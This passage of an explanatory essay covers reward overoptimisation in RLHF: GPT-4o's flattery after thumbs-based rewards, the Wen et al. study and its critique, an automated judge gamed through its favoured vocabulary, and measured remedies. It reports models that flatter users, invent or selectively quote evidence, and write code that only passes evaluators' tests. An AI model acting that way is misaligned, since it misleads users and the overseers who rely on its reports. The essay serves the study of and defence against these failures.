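The update had introduced a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping flattery in check. Suppose an honest answer scores 2 on the primary reward and 0 on users' reactions, while a flattering one scores 0 and 3. The honest answer scores higher overall, 2 to 1.5, if users' reactions count half as much as the primary reward, but the flattering answer scores higher, 3 to 2,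 if they count equally. A thumbs-down is usually a useful sign that something went wrong, so the new reward could improve many answers and still do harm if it counted too heavily.

OpenAI had evidence of the problem before the launch. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a report from DeepLearning.AI, some testers found the model slightly "off", but the company went ahead because trials with users gave good results. Those trials also relied on users' immediate reactions, so they were unlikely to show that the model had learned to please people too much. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The same gap between immediate reactions and considered judgements appeared in the Twitter study of engagement ranking.

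The thumbs data may not have been the only cause. The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's early assessment that several changes, including ones involving memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial but may together have made the model flatter users. The episode shows that optimising for approval can go wrong in a widely used product, but it doesn't provide a curve like Gao and colleagues', because OpenAI's explanation doesn't include measurements of how the true reward changed during training.

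Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), tried to measure approval and correctness separately. They trained one language model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the stories, they used two reward models, one trained on general human preferences and one on judgements of this task. They rewarded the programming model when its code passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer, with access to the story, or ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run.

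| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, so most of the extra approval went to wrong outputs. After training, the story model invented or selectively quoted evidence for wrong answers. The programming model wrote only partly correct code that was harder to read and still passed evaluators' tests.

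In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) seriously challenge the story results. They examined the code and found that it cut the stories off so early that about 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models never saw the stories. A language model trained this way can learn only to sound right. When they reran the training, the language model answered either "A" or "B" about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

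They then supplied the full stories, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. When they trained this model with the reward model trained on general preferences, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the learned reward rose. The cuts therefore explain most of the earlier failure to improve, but the earlier decline in accuracy may also have depended on the older model or on its answering without reasoning first.

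In a reply in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the original team argues that the set-up is realistic because many companies can't afford to train on long texts and people with limited time can't check every answer against a long document. This is a fair description of some real supervision, but it narrows the finding. Training on approval taught the model to mislead when neither the model nor the reward model had the information needed to find the right answer.

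The programming result is less doubtful. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect. They didn't repeat the human evaluations for either task. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but question how often ordinary training produces misleading behaviour.

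Wahi describes a 2026 case in which an automated judge, rather than people, scored a system for finding defects. An automated process revised the system's written instructions to improve its scores. One revision adopted vocabulary that the judge scored highly, and the share of the system's explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the share of reported defects that were real didn't improve. In a separate incident, incorrect labels led the revision process to remove correct compliance rules. Neither case involved further training of a language model, so a KL penalty during training would not have prevented them.

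### Which remedies have measured effects

Collecting more comparisons has the clearest measured benefit, but as the √log *M* formula implies, each further improvement takes far more comparisons than the last. The choice of answers to compare also matters. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, training the reward model on the language model's own answers, rather than those in the dataset, doubled the reward variance and raised accuracy on the language model's answers from 58.7% to 66.0%. Reward models that were accurate on the dataset but not on the language model's own answers tended to cause overoptimisation.

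As training changes the language model's answers, the comparisons go out of date, so developers can collect fresh ones and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated what this should achieve if α and β stay the same in every round. Splitting a distance *d* into *k* equal rounds adds

$$\beta\,d\,\log k$$

to the gold reward. At the distance where a single round would peak, two rounds would bring 69% more improvement than one. This is a prediction from the fitted curve, not a measurement. It can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds, and fresh comparisons from the same raters would repeat any mistake those raters consistently make.

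Another remedy is an ensemble, which combines the scores of separately trained reward models, for instance by taking the lowest. If three models each have an independent 10% chance of overrating a certain bad answer, the chance that all three overrate it is one in a thousand. But models that learned from the same misleading comparisons may all overrate it. Aouad and colleagues cite research that fits this reasoning. Thomas Coste and colleagues found in 2024 that ensembles help against overoptimisation, and Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that they "mitigate but do not eliminate" it.

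The evidence for penalties on divergence is weaker than their popularity suggests. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the learned reward at a given divergence but not the gold reward. Its effect on the gold reward was the same as stopping early, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings. In Tien and colleagues' robot tasks, a penalty for behaviour unlike the training data made performance worse, because the robot learned to exploit the network that estimated the divergence. Limiting divergence also helps little if the error is already common in the starting model's answers.

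Stopping at the right point works if the developer can find it. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, finds that point using answers that have both learned and true scores. In their experiments, it gave a better balance between true reward and divergence than ordinary best-of-*n* sampling. The developer still has to get the true scores from a source that doesn't share the reward model's errors, so the user trials before the GPT-4o launch would not have qualified.
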